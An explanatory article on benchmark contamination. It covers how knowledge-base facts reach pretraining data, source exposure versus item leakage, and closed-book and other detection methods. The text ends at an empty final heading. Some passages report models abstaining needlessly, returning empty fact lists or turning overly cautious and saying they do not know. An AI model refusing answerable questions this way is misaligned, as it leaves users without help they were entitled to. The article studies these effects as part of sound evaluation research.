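# When a language model has already seen the knowledge base behind a benchmark: inflated scores and how evaluators detect them

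## How the same facts reach both the training data and the test

A large language model is a program that continues text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have it predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. They adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions. The model can later recall some of the facts in that text. For example, it can often name the capital of Peru without being given a document. Researchers call such facts the model's parametric knowledge because they come from the parameters alone.

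Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Writing thousands of good questions by hand takes a long time, so many benchmark builders generate them from a knowledge base, a structured store of facts about named things. Wikidata, Wikipedia's volunteer-edited sister project, is a common source, and older benchmarks often used Freebase, a similar database that Google has since closed. The facts in these databases are public, and many of them also appear on the web pages used for pretraining. A model may therefore answer from memory a question meant to test whether it can read a document, search a database or repair a faulty record, even if that question never appeared in its training data.

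### One fact and the questions it can yield

Wikidata stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, each written as an identifier. For example, it records that the composer Franz Liszt was a citizen of the Kingdom of Hungary using Q41309 for Liszt, P27 for "country of citizenship" and Q171150 for the Kingdom of Hungary. Identifiers distinguish things that share a name, and they are the same in every language. When people treat triples as links between nodes, they call the whole store a knowledge graph. In this example, the nodes are Liszt and the Kingdom of Hungary, and the link is citizenship.

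The simplest way to turn a triple into a question is to use a template, a sentence with a gap for the subject. The template "Of which country was ___ a citizen?" turns the Liszt triple into "Of which country was Franz Liszt a citizen?", with "Kingdom of Hungary" as the expected answer. The same template works for every other person in the database who has a citizenship entry. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used templates to build LAMA, an early and influential test. LAMA has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 Wikidata relations and one template per relation, with the object left blank for the model to fill, as in "The native language of Mammootty is ___" (Malayalam).

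A builder can also chain triples. Combining Liszt's citizenship with the fact that he composed the *Faust Symphony* gives the multi-hop question "Of which country was the composer of the *Faust Symphony* a citizen?" Liszt is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item that links the two facts. *LastingBench* (2025) notes that the builders of MuSiQue, a well-known multi-hop benchmark, composed their questions from single-fact ones in this way. Other builders follow paths through the graph and write a question for each path. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a medical test built this way, with paths of two to five triples.

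Database queries offer another way in. In SPARQL, the query language for Wikidata, the Liszt question looks like this:

`SELECT ?country WHERE { wd:Q41309 wdt:P27 ?country }`

The line means "find everything that stands in relation P27 to Q41309", and Q171150 is the answer that matches the triple. A builder can run such queries in bulk to collect facts, or can give a model the English question and grade the query it writes. *WikiVQABench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pictures, collects facts in bulk. Its builders match a picture to a Wikidata entry and fetch every triple that starts from the entry. They then drop relations that occur fewer than ten times in their corpus and turn the remaining triples into plain sentences, on which the questions are based.

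### Routes into the training text

Turning triples into sentences is also a way to make pretraining data. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text for training language models. With help from Wikimedia Deutschland, they converted all of Wikidata, some 100 million items and several billion statements, into text for the collection. In their published example, the triple "Q41309 — P:27 — Q171150" becomes "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary."

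The line has no verb, and names replace the codes. Each entry also repeats its content in every language for which Wikidata has a translation, so a single fact can appear many times. If a developer includes this part of Common Corpus in pretraining, the model will have been trained on the answer to "Of which country was Franz Liszt a citizen?" in almost the same words as the question, even though nobody added the question itself to the data.

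Some models may not have been trained on Wikidata. Langlais and colleagues write that "Wikidata has hardly been used in language models" because the database had been available only in formats suited to data exchange, not training. The largest earlier attempt they know of to use it for training is KELM, a set of 15 million sentences that Google generated from English-language statements, which is small compared with several billion statements.

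*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which Wikidata was turned into training text for a Dutch model. The team ruled out Wikipedia because its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. Wikidata has no such condition, so they used it instead. Their scripts turned triples into Dutch sentences, such as "Willem-Alexander heeft de titel Prins van Oranje" (Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange), and a language model then reworded the sentences to make them less monotonous. After filtering out trivial facts and people without a Wikipedia page, they had 1.3 billion tokens, between 3 and 4 percent of the Dutch text in the corpus. Developers who avoid restrictive licences therefore have a reason to train models directly on Wikidata. The makers of the large closed models do not publish their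 training data, so it is unknown whether they do the same.

Indirect routes are much more common. Wikipedia covers many of the same facts in prose, and developers value it as training text. Kaffee and Johnson, in *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination*, point out that deliberately excluding it achieves little, because Wikipedia makes up a substantial part of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers use. Liszt's nationality also appears in concert programmes, obituaries, school worksheets and record reviews, and each repetition makes a model more likely to recall it.

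Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked the indirect route fact by fact in *MAPLE*. They extracted triples from a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia, matched them to Wikidata identifiers and, after filtering, had 3,254 short-answer questions. To test whether OLMo2, a model with a public training corpus, could have learned each fact from a Wikipedia sentence, they looked in the original article for sentences that named both the subject and object of the triple, and used a relation-extraction program to confirm that a sentence expressed the right relation. They then searched the corpus for an exact copy of that sentence and found one for 1,303 triples, or 40 percent.

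That figure is a lower bound, because exact matching misses facts that the corpus states in other words and facts that the extraction program failed to pick up. The remaining 60 percent may therefore be in the corpus too. Even when a fact does match, the model had the opportunity to learn it but may not have retained it.

### Exposure to the source and leakage of the question

Training data can expose a model to a benchmark's answers in two ways. In source exposure, the pretraining text contained the facts that the builders used to make the benchmark. In item leakage, the training data contained the benchmark's own questions or answers, word for word or reworded. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish the two by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. The Liszt question is a case of source exposure, because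 the line in Common Corpus would still be there if the question had been kept secret. If its author posted the question and answer online and a web crawler collected the page, that would be item leakage, because secrecy would have prevented it.

A private test set, the usual remedy for leakage, therefore does nothing about source exposure. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a confidential clinical genomics benchmark written from published case reports. No question has leaked, but the case reports are in ordinary web crawls. They call this form of contamination "derivative", and it is the only one in their scheme for which they found no established name in the literature.

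Most research on contamination concerns item leakage. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, gathered 566 reports of contamination, which they defined as evaluation data appearing in pretraining corpora. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists as sources the benchmark files that crawlers pick up from public repositories, along with blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that preserve the problems.

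*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are models that have only been through pretraining. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep writing after it had answered, and counted the other test questions it reproduced in full with their reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

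On TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual questions that draws on the web and Wikipedia, none of the four models reproduced more than 0.3 percent of the questions. This low rate of item leakage doesn't rule out source exposure. The researchers were looking for questions, so a model could have seen nearly every fact behind TriviaQA in training and still given the same result.

Fill-in-the-blank tests make it harder to distinguish a leaked test item from ordinary text that contains the same fact. A web page with the sentence "The native language of Mammootty is Malayalam" contains both the fact and, apart from the gap, the test item. Sainz and colleagues list LAMA among the test sets found in C4, a cleaned-up web crawl, but a text match does not reveal whether someone copied the benchmark or wrote the sentence independently. The secrecy test can still distinguish the two cases in principle, because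 hiding LAMA would not have changed a page whose author had never seen it.

Questions that chain several facts together can reuse facts from the training data without repeating whole chains. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* draws its medical test questions from the same graph as its training questions and deliberately lets single triples recur. Most test questions share at least one triple with a training question, but only 1.0 percent contain a complete three-triple chain from the training set. A model trained this way may have learned many of the triples in a test question and still have to combine them.

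### When knowing the answer is fair

Relying on memory is legitimate when a test is meant to measure recall, as in the yearly LM-KBC contest, which Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues describe in *LM-KBC 2025*. Entrants get a language model to list, say, the countries that border Greece, without using search engines or any other outside source. The organisers take the correct answers from Wikidata. Joo and colleagues go further and *require* that the model has seen the source, because they test techniques for drawing stored facts out of a model, and a fact the model never saw would count unfairly against a technique. The sentence about Liszt in the training text is therefore necessary for a fair test of that kind, but it undermines a test of whether a model can find his citizenship in a supplied document.

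Whether a score is inflated depends on what it is meant to measure. Psychologists have long called this issue construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon in question. Angulo and colleagues apply the same idea when they count prior access as contamination if it lets a system reach the score by a route other than the claimed capability. *ConStat* (2024) instead defines contamination by its outcome, as performance on a benchmark that does not carry over to the real task, whatever the cause. Under either definition, evaluators have to name the ability a score stands for before they can call the score inflated. The amount of inflation is the gap between the score and what the model would have got by that ability alone.

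### What recall does to a score

Suppose that a benchmark claims to measure reasoning over supplied documents. Let *k* be the share of questions that a model answers from memory, and *r* its success rate on the rest, where it has to reason. The score *S* is then

S = k + (1 − k)r

Recalled questions contribute *k*, on the assumption that all of them come out right. The remaining share, 1 − *k*, contributes at the rate *r*. Take two invented models:

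| Model | k | r | From recall | From reasoning | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 | 0.61 |

Model B ranks higher than model A, although it reasons its way to the answer in 35 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for A. The inflation is *S* − *r*, which simplifies to *k*(1 − *r*). It is 0.05 for A and 0.26 for B. The same share of recalled questions adds more to a model's score when the model is worse at reasoning its way to the answer. With the other numbers fixed, B overtakes A once it recalls more than about 31 percent of the questions.

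A leaderboard shows only *S*. Since *r* = (*S* − *k*)/(1 − *k*), a score of 0.61 could come from a model that recalls nothing and reasons at 0.61, from one that recalls a fifth of the questions and reasons at 0.51, or from model B. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes this difficulty in general terms, calling benchmark scores a mixture of two qualitatively different capacities. Bean and colleagues recommend that builders test any background knowledge directly and adjust the scores. They are concerned with models that fail because they lack a fact, but the same measurement would also help to estimate *k*.

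The formula makes two assumptions, and either could be wrong. The first is that recalled answers are always correct. Models can recall facts incorrectly. For example, the BERT-large model that Petroni and colleagues tested ranked Rome just ahead of Florence as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence. If only 80 percent of recalled answers are correct, models A and B both score 0.53 and the false ranking disappears.

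The other assumption is that recalled questions are no easier than the rest. They may well be easier, since a model has more information to reason from when a question is about a famous composer. Suppose that B could have reasoned out 70 percent of the questions it recalled. By reasoning alone, it would then score 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49 on the whole test, almost the same as A, and the inflation would be 0.12 instead of 0.26.

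Published figures on item leakage allow a rough check of both. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes an adjusted score that marks every leaked question wrong and keeps the total number of questions the same. In the formula, this score is *S* − *k*, or (1 − *k*)*r*, which is lower than *r* whenever any questions leak. With this adjustment, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.17 to 68.55, and the model falls from first to last among the four models.

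The drop in score is much smaller when accuracy is calculated only on the questions not flagged as leaked. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the adjustment lowers the model's score from 91.21 to 17.21. But 80.1 percent of the questions were flagged, so the model answered about 87 percent of the others correctly, against about 92 percent of the flagged ones. On OpenBookQA the two rates are roughly 97 and 99 percent. These figures could mean that the model would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway, or that the strict matching rule missed many other leaked questions.

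Source exposure adds a further complication, because a model can recall only some of the facts a question requires. Given a document about Liszt's life and the question about the *Faust Symphony*, a model may remember who composed the work and take only his citizenship from the document. It has then skipped the step of identifying the composer, which the chain was meant to test. Neither "recalled" nor "reasoned" describes such a question accurately, and if it is counted as reasoned, *r* partly reflects memory.

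## Three views of what a score on familiar facts means

Researchers disagree about what a score means when the model has already seen the facts behind the questions. Some discard the score because it could come from memory. Others accept it, either because they set out to measure memory or because they think memory does not supply the skill they are testing. Those in the middle argue that no test fully separates knowledge from reasoning, so evaluators should report how far a score depends on familiar facts.

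Part of the disagreement is about definitions, which experiments cannot settle. But each view also rests on factual claims, and some of these fit poorly with published results, including results from the people who make those claims.

### Discarding scores that could come from memory

*How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HybridRAG-Bench, a benchmark for systems that search outside sources for relevant passages or triples and give them to a language model before it answers. Developers want to know how much the search contributes, but a correct answer does not show that it helped if the model could already answer the question. Lin and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks, which draw on Freebase, Wikidata and similar sources, can overstate what such systems achieve.

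Their remedy relies on the knowledge cutoff, the stated date after which a model's pretraining data contains little or nothing. They generate questions from recent scientific papers and assume that every document, fact and answer is newer than the cutoff. If so, they argue, a model cannot answer correctly from memory alone.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, hold a stricter version of this view. They point out that a new document can contain old knowledge, as when someone republishes an exam question, so they require the fact itself to be new. They look for Wikidata entries that changed after a model's cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and call the resulting questions "strictly contamination-free".

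By that standard, HybridRAG-Bench has a gap. Recent machine learning papers usually restate methods and results that are years old, so even when a paper is newer than the cutoff, a question generated from it may test a fact that predates the cutoff.

The benchmark's own results give some reason for concern. Lin and colleagues included closed-book runs, in which a model gets the question without the documents or knowledge base it is meant to use. Four models, tested with three prompting methods, answered 23 to 44 percent of the questions correctly.

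One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, had a closed-book accuracy of 7 to 26 percent on multi-hop questions and 56 to 92 percent on counterfactual questions. A counterfactual question changes a detail, such as the method used in a study, and asks how the outcome would differ, so general understanding of the field may be enough to answer it. In the set about governance and policy, counterfactual questions made up 18 percent of the questions but accounted for about 42 percent of the model's correct closed-book answers when it reasoned step by step. Without them, its accuracy would have been about 27 percent instead of 39.

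These figures undermine the inference that if a fact is new, a correct answer about it came from the documents. They do not prove that the models had seen the facts. A model can also answer correctly by inference from general knowledge, by a lucky guess, or because the language model that grades the answers accepts a vague one.

Lin and colleagues reasonably reply that memory can help a model answer, as long as it is not enough on its own. With the best retrieval method, DeepSeek V3.2 scored between 69 and 76 percent, compared with 35 to 44 percent in closed-book runs. They also found that closed-book scores rose only modestly with model size, and they take this as a sign that success does not come mainly from memorization. These results are enough to support comparisons between retrieval methods that use the same model.

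Subtracting the closed-book score is not enough to measure the contribution of the search, because supplied material can change a model's willingness to answer as well as the information it has. On the governance questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 43.6 percent with no documents and 41.8 percent with ordinary text retrieval. On the counterfactual questions in that set, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 92 percent when it reasoned without documents to 23 percent with text retrieval. Lin and colleagues inspected outputs from a related method, which adds neighbouring facts from the knowledge graph, and found that the model often became too cautious and replied that it did not know.

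Changed facts raise a different problem, because what a model learned can conflict with the document. A model may have learned that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, while the document says he plays for Inter Miami. Wu and colleagues include the outdated team as a wrong option in their multiple-choice version. A wrong answer could then mean that the model read badly or that it relied on its memory instead of the text. Wu and colleagues could fairly reply that a good reader should follow the text, since their prompts tell models to use it. But the test then measures the ability to read text that contradicts what the model learned, which is narrower than reading ability in general.

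### Measuring the memory itself

Some researchers test a model on facts it has already seen because they want to measure recall. Testing language models on Wikidata facts goes back to LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test by Petroni and colleagues, who counted a model as knowing a fact if it could supply the missing word. BERT's training data included English Wikipedia, and LAMA's Wikidata facts came from a dataset that matches each fact to Wikipedia text. BERT had therefore very probably seen these facts, which a fair test of recall requires.

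Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with a conventional relation-extraction program that was given the sentences stating the facts. BERT-large had only what it learned in training, but it performed about as well as the program did with help matching names. On 305 rewritten reading-comprehension questions, BERT-large's top ten guesses included the correct word 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent for a supervised system.

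A correct word in the blank may be a guess. If most people in a test set speak French, a model that always answers "French" will score well. Petroni and colleagues therefore included a frequency baseline, which ranks answers by how often they occur for each relation in the test data. Its score is the highest a model can get while ignoring the subject. Only a score above that baseline is evidence that the model knows something about individual people or places.

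A recall score can be too high because of guessing, but it can also be too low because the prompt is awkwardly worded. Petroni and colleagues found that a different template sometimes retrieved more facts, so they describe their results as a lower bound on a model's knowledge.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, drop the fixed questions altogether. Their benchmark, BeQu, gives a model the name of something that has a Wikipedia article and has it list every fact it knows as triples. Another language model compares the list with the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Precision is the share of the model's triples that the reference texts support, and recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's list covers. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

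F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, when GPT-5.4 listed facts about the Donald L. Conner House, it named Bruce Goff as the architect and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference texts contradicted both statements. Across a sample of 500 entities, GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1 of the 20 models tested, 0.378, with 67.1 percent precision and 26.4 percent recall. No model's recall exceeded 35 percent.

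This design makes leaked questions less of a problem because there is no short answer key to memorize. A developer could raise a model's score by teaching it more of Wikipedia, but that would actually improve the ability BeQu measures.

Its weakness is that a model may leave out facts it could have recalled. Giordano and Razniewski ran Claude Opus 4.6 at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Recall rose from 17.2 to 30.6 percent, although the weights were the same. In another test, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of safety training.

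A sound defence of BeQu is that it was designed to measure *stated* knowledge, and a user who receives an empty list gains nothing from facts the model withheld. But this also means that other evaluators should not use a low BeQu score as evidence that models can't answer their own benchmark from memory. A model that lists few facts about Liszt may still name his citizenship when a question calls for it.

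### When exposure may not supply the skill

Prior knowledge can also be acceptable in a test of something other than memory, if knowing the source is not enough to answer the questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about research papers in *RPC-Bench*. They took questions from peer reviewers and answers from the papers' authors, rewrote them with the help of language models, and had people check those in the validation and test sets. The test set has 2,787 questions about 200 papers. A model receives the paper and has to explain, for example, why the authors chose a method or what caused a result.

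Chen and colleagues accept that models may have seen some of the papers in pretraining. But they argue that answering takes more than recalling a single passage, because a model must find evidence in a long document and combine information from several sections. They think a model, like a researcher, can have seen a paper before without understanding it.

They also argue from the scores that memory is not the main cause of success. If it were, newer models should do steadily better, but in their results the newer version scored higher in some model families and lower in others. The scores below combine correctness and completeness on a scale from 0 to 100.

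| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.20 | GPT-5.2 | 65.40 | −2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.48 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.64 | +6.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.79 | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.46 | +0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.31 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.91 | +0.60 |
| GLM-4.5 | 59.24 | GLM-4.7 | 53.02 | −6.22 |

The inference is weak because it assumes that a newer model has seen more of the test papers than its predecessor. If both versions had seen them, memory could help both equally and the scores could still move in either direction. The versions also differ in many ways besides their pretraining data. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers averaged 3,925 characters, nearly twice the length of its predecessor's, and longer answers can be more complete.

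A test can depend on memory even if scores on it improve unevenly from one model to the next. This happens with BeQu, where models get only a name and have to rely on memory. Giordano and Razniewski compared nine OpenAI models in order of release on 200 entities. F1 rose from 0.192 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.507 for GPT-5.5, but it was 0.232 for GPT-5, 0.453 for GPT-5.1 and 0.284 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the most precise model in the series but had a recall of only 17 percent, which they attribute to a conservative style of output.

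A different result from Chen and colleagues supports their case better. When they gave models the papers as page images instead of text, GPT-5's score fell from 68.20 to 57.07. On one question about a paper's training settings, GPT-5 gave the correct values from the text (rank 32, learning rate 0.0001) but wrong ones from the images (64 and 0.0005). A model that was only reciting a remembered paper would not depend so much on the format, so at least part of GPT-5's score comes from reading the document it was given.

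The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining 57 points comes from memory. A closed-book run on the same questions would give a better idea. Chen and colleagues reserved papers from 2024 for the test set to limit overlap with pretraining, but some of these, including *Eureka* and *AnimateDiff*, had been online as preprints since 2023. They also chose most of the accepted papers in their collection from those with at least 50 citations. Blog posts, surveys and later articles are most likely to explain highly cited papers, and a model may have learned the explanation of a method from one of those.

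### Reporting how far a score depends on familiarity

The positions so far assume that evaluators can tell remembering from reasoning, at least in principle. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that the two are hard to separate even on simple questions. They studied factual recall, not contaminated benchmarks, but their results bear directly on what a benchmark score means.

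They used models in which a user can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off without changing the weights: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 2,000 factual questions without any outside source, and most of the questions needed only one fact. For each question, the researchers sampled up to 100 answers and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* out of *n* sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

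pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 3 of 100 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.03 and pass@10 is about 0.27. A high value at large *k* means the model can produce the correct answer, even if it seldom does on the first attempt.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, in some cases nearly doubling the score at large *k*. Helping a model break complicated questions into parts probably doesn't fully explain the gain, because 903 of the 1,000 questions in one set needed only a single step, and the questions labelled as complex showed no clear extra gain. Gekhman and colleagues caution that there were few complex questions, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

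They then looked for the cause in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on the first set, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the second. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching reasoning on. The model seems to use the extra tokens for computation that does not appear in the words. On the first set, though, performance peaked at about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

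Filler never matched real reasoning, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters too. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts that the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. With the earlier kings listed in the prompt, it correctly named Birendra. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

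The same process can mislead a model. On the first set, 41.4 percent of final answers were correct when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was wrong. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

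These results make it harder to split a score into *k*, the share of questions answered from memory, and *r*, the success rate on the rest, because turning on reasoning can raise both. If a reasoning model beats its non-reasoning version on multi-hop questions from Wikidata, it may be better at chaining facts, better at recalling them, or both. A closed-book run also has to use the same reasoning setting as the main test, or it will give a wrong estimate of how much the model can recall.

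The effect of reasoning varies with the model and the task. In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, more reasoning effort helped Claude Opus 4.6 list facts about an entity but made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results are compatible with those from tests that switched reasoning on and off, because Giordano and Razniewski compared low, medium and high effort, and listing facts is a different task from finding one hard-to-reach answer.

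Researchers who prefer new facts can also use this evidence to support their view. If extra reasoning improves recall, that is one more reason to test a model on facts it never saw and so cannot recall. The argument holds if the model really has no memory of those facts, which is difficult to show. An evaluator who cannot show it needs some way to report how familiar the questions were.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Know2Guess*. Their benchmark has 960 real questions from five public datasets and 240 invented ones that have no supported answer, such as who painted a mural in a town that does not exist. A model should answer the real questions and abstain on the invented ones. Meng and colleagues report accuracy, justified abstention and unnecessary abstention separately, and they label each real question's contamination risk as low, medium or high.

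Reporting results on real and invented questions separately reveals differences that a single figure would hide. Qwen3-8B abstained on every invented question in the test set but also on 36 percent of the real ones, so the first result alone could overstate its awareness of its own limits. Llama-3-8B answered 41 percent of the real questions correctly but abstained on only 11 percent of the invented ones. A shorter prompt raised its abstention on the invented questions to 73 percent and lowered its accuracy on the real ones to 37 percent, so these results depend partly on the prompt's wording.

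The contamination labels are much less informative. Meng and colleagues assigned them from signs such as how prominent the subject is and how the source phrases the question, without checking any training data. A prominent subject may also be easier for other reasons. To allow for this, they compared high-risk and low-risk questions that matched in other respects, but the result depended on how they did the matching:

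| Questions matched by | Pairs | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question group, subject area and question type | 10 | +10.0 | −10.0 |
| Subject area only | 105 | +8.6 | +8.6 |
| Question group only | 59 | −10.2 | +42.4 |

The last two columns give accuracy on high-risk questions minus accuracy on low-risk ones, in percentage points. "Question group" is the benchmark's own division of the real questions into more prominent, less prominent and reworded ones. We can infer little about memory from a gap that changes sign in this way, so Meng and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive.

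The invented questions are also flawed, because their wording distinguishes them from real ones. A simple classifier that used only letters and words ranked invented questions as more likely to be invented than real ones about 98 percent of the time. A model could therefore abstain because of how a question is worded, rather than because it lacks the answer.

These problems do not refute the case for reporting familiarity, but evaluators need more than a label based on how well known a subject seems. They need a measure closer to what the model has learned, for example a closed-book run with the same prompt or a search of the training corpus.

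### One question under four claims

The question "Of which country was the composer of the *Faust Symphony* a citizen?" is a fair test of only some claims. Suppose a model remembers both that Liszt composed the symphony and which country he was a citizen of.

| Claim about the model | What the model receives | Does remembering the facts make the test unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| It knows facts about composers | The question alone | No. Memory is what the score measures. |
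| It can combine facts it has learned | The question alone | No, provided that it combines them and has not learned the final answer as a single association. |
| It can find an answer in a document | The question and a biography of Liszt | Yes. It could answer without reading the biography. |
| It gives music students correct answers | The question and whatever the product normally supplies | No, if the test questions are as familiar as those that students ask. |

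The words and the correct answer are the same in every row, so a single accuracy figure does not show which row applies. The second row is the hardest to check because a model needs the separate facts to combine them, but repeated exposure to those facts also makes a shortcut more likely. If many web pages mention the *Faust Symphony* and Hungary together, the model may answer "Hungary" without identifying Liszt.

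New facts do not always make a better test, as the last row shows. Students mostly ask about well-known composers, so a test restricted to facts from the past few months would give a poor estimate of how the product performs for them. A score on familiar facts would overstate performance for a company that wants to search its own confidential files, because the model will not have seen them.

### Disagreements that evidence can address

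Evaluators have to choose the claim for themselves, but several of the premises behind these positions are open to test.

- **How much does exposure to the source raise scores when the questions have not leaked?** Wu and colleagues found that scores commonly fell on facts newer than a model's cutoff. Chen and colleagues expect memory to matter little when a task requires a model to work through a supplied document.
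- **What does the model retain?** It could remember whole facts, associations between names, or identifiers such as Q41309. Associations alone could produce correct answers to multi-hop questions without any chaining.
- **Can evaluators detect exposure?** The unstable comparisons in Know2Guess show that guesses about which questions are familiar are a poor substitute for evidence from the training data or the model's behaviour.
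- **Does replacing real names isolate reasoning?** Renaming should remove the help that memory gives, but it may also make a task harder or less natural in other ways.
- **Do new or invented facts leave the model with nothing useful to recall?** Wu and colleagues hold that facts which changed after the cutoff meet this condition. The closed-book scores on HybridRAG-Bench show that recent sources alone do not prevent correct answers without documents.

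## Does seeing the source raise scores when the test questions were not seen?

Seeing the source raises a model's scores when it has to answer from memory. In the clearest experiment so far, researchers removed every mention of certain people and places from a training corpus, and accuracy on facts about them fell by about 15 percentage points. The help counts as inflation when a test supplies a document or a database, but how much exposure helps on those tests is far less certain.

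Few evaluators can afford to train models, so most use cheaper designs. These can show that part of a score might come from memory, but not that the memory came from seeing the source.

### Answering without the documents

The easiest check is a closed-book run, in which the model answers without the documents. Kim, Park and Han (2026) did this in *Hi-Q* with GPT-4o-mini, the model they used to test a new method of searching documents for multi-hop questions. They took 1,000 questions each from the benchmarks MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and 2WikiMultihopQA, which draws on Wikipedia and Wikidata. The scores below are for exact match, the percentage of answers that match a reference answer word for word.

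| Benchmark | Closed-book | With documents | Difference | Estimated success on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 13.1 | 37.4 | 24.3 | 28.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 23.1 | 62.0 | 38.9 | 50.6 |
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 57.4 | 28.0 | 39.7 |

To isolate what the documents add, the earlier formula for recalled questions subtracts the closed-book score and then divides by the share of questions the model did not recall. On MuSiQue, subtraction alone leaves 24.3 points, and dividing that by 86.9 percent gives the 28 percent success rate in the last column.

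Even the corrected figure does not measure reasoning alone, because a model can remember a bridge entity without knowing the final answer. Kim and colleagues saw this in GPT-5, which often supplied bridge entities that no search had returned. GPT-5 also scored 25.0 percent on MuSiQue without documents, nearly twice GPT-4o-mini's score.

Subtracting the no-document score can also give a negative result. Kim and colleagues tested a coding agent, in which the model writes programs to search the documents. It scored 16.5 percent on 2WikiMultihopQA, 6.6 points below the same model with no documents. But the agent scored higher on F1, which here gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, by 34.7 to 28.8. Some of its answers were probably right but worded differently. Whatever the cause, the difference of −6.6 points cannot measure how much reasoning the agent did.

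Kim and colleagues argue that memory should affect all the methods they compare about equally, since all use the same model. But if every method can recall the same 13 percent of answers, the differences between their scores shrink by 13 percent, even though the ranking stays the same. They also tested a strict version of their method that had to ground every answer in a document. On 634 MuSiQue questions, it scored 47.6 percent, against 47.5 for the ordinary version, so answers without support in the documents probably don't explain the score. However, a model can recall an answer first and then find a document to cite for it.

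*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) states the usual assumption, that a correct answer without documents reflects knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Guessing complicates this, especially in multiple-choice tests. *CLADE* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had to pick the right disease for a drug from five options. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not name, it was right 25.1 percent of the time, where blind guessing would give 20 percent. The standard correction for guessing is

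k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

where *c* is the success rate of guessing. Here it gives (0.251 − 0.200) / 0.800, or about 6.4 percent. Even this may be too high. A model that could rule out one implausible disease per question, and then guessed among the other four, would score 25 percent without knowing any of the answers.

### One benchmark, two closed-book scores

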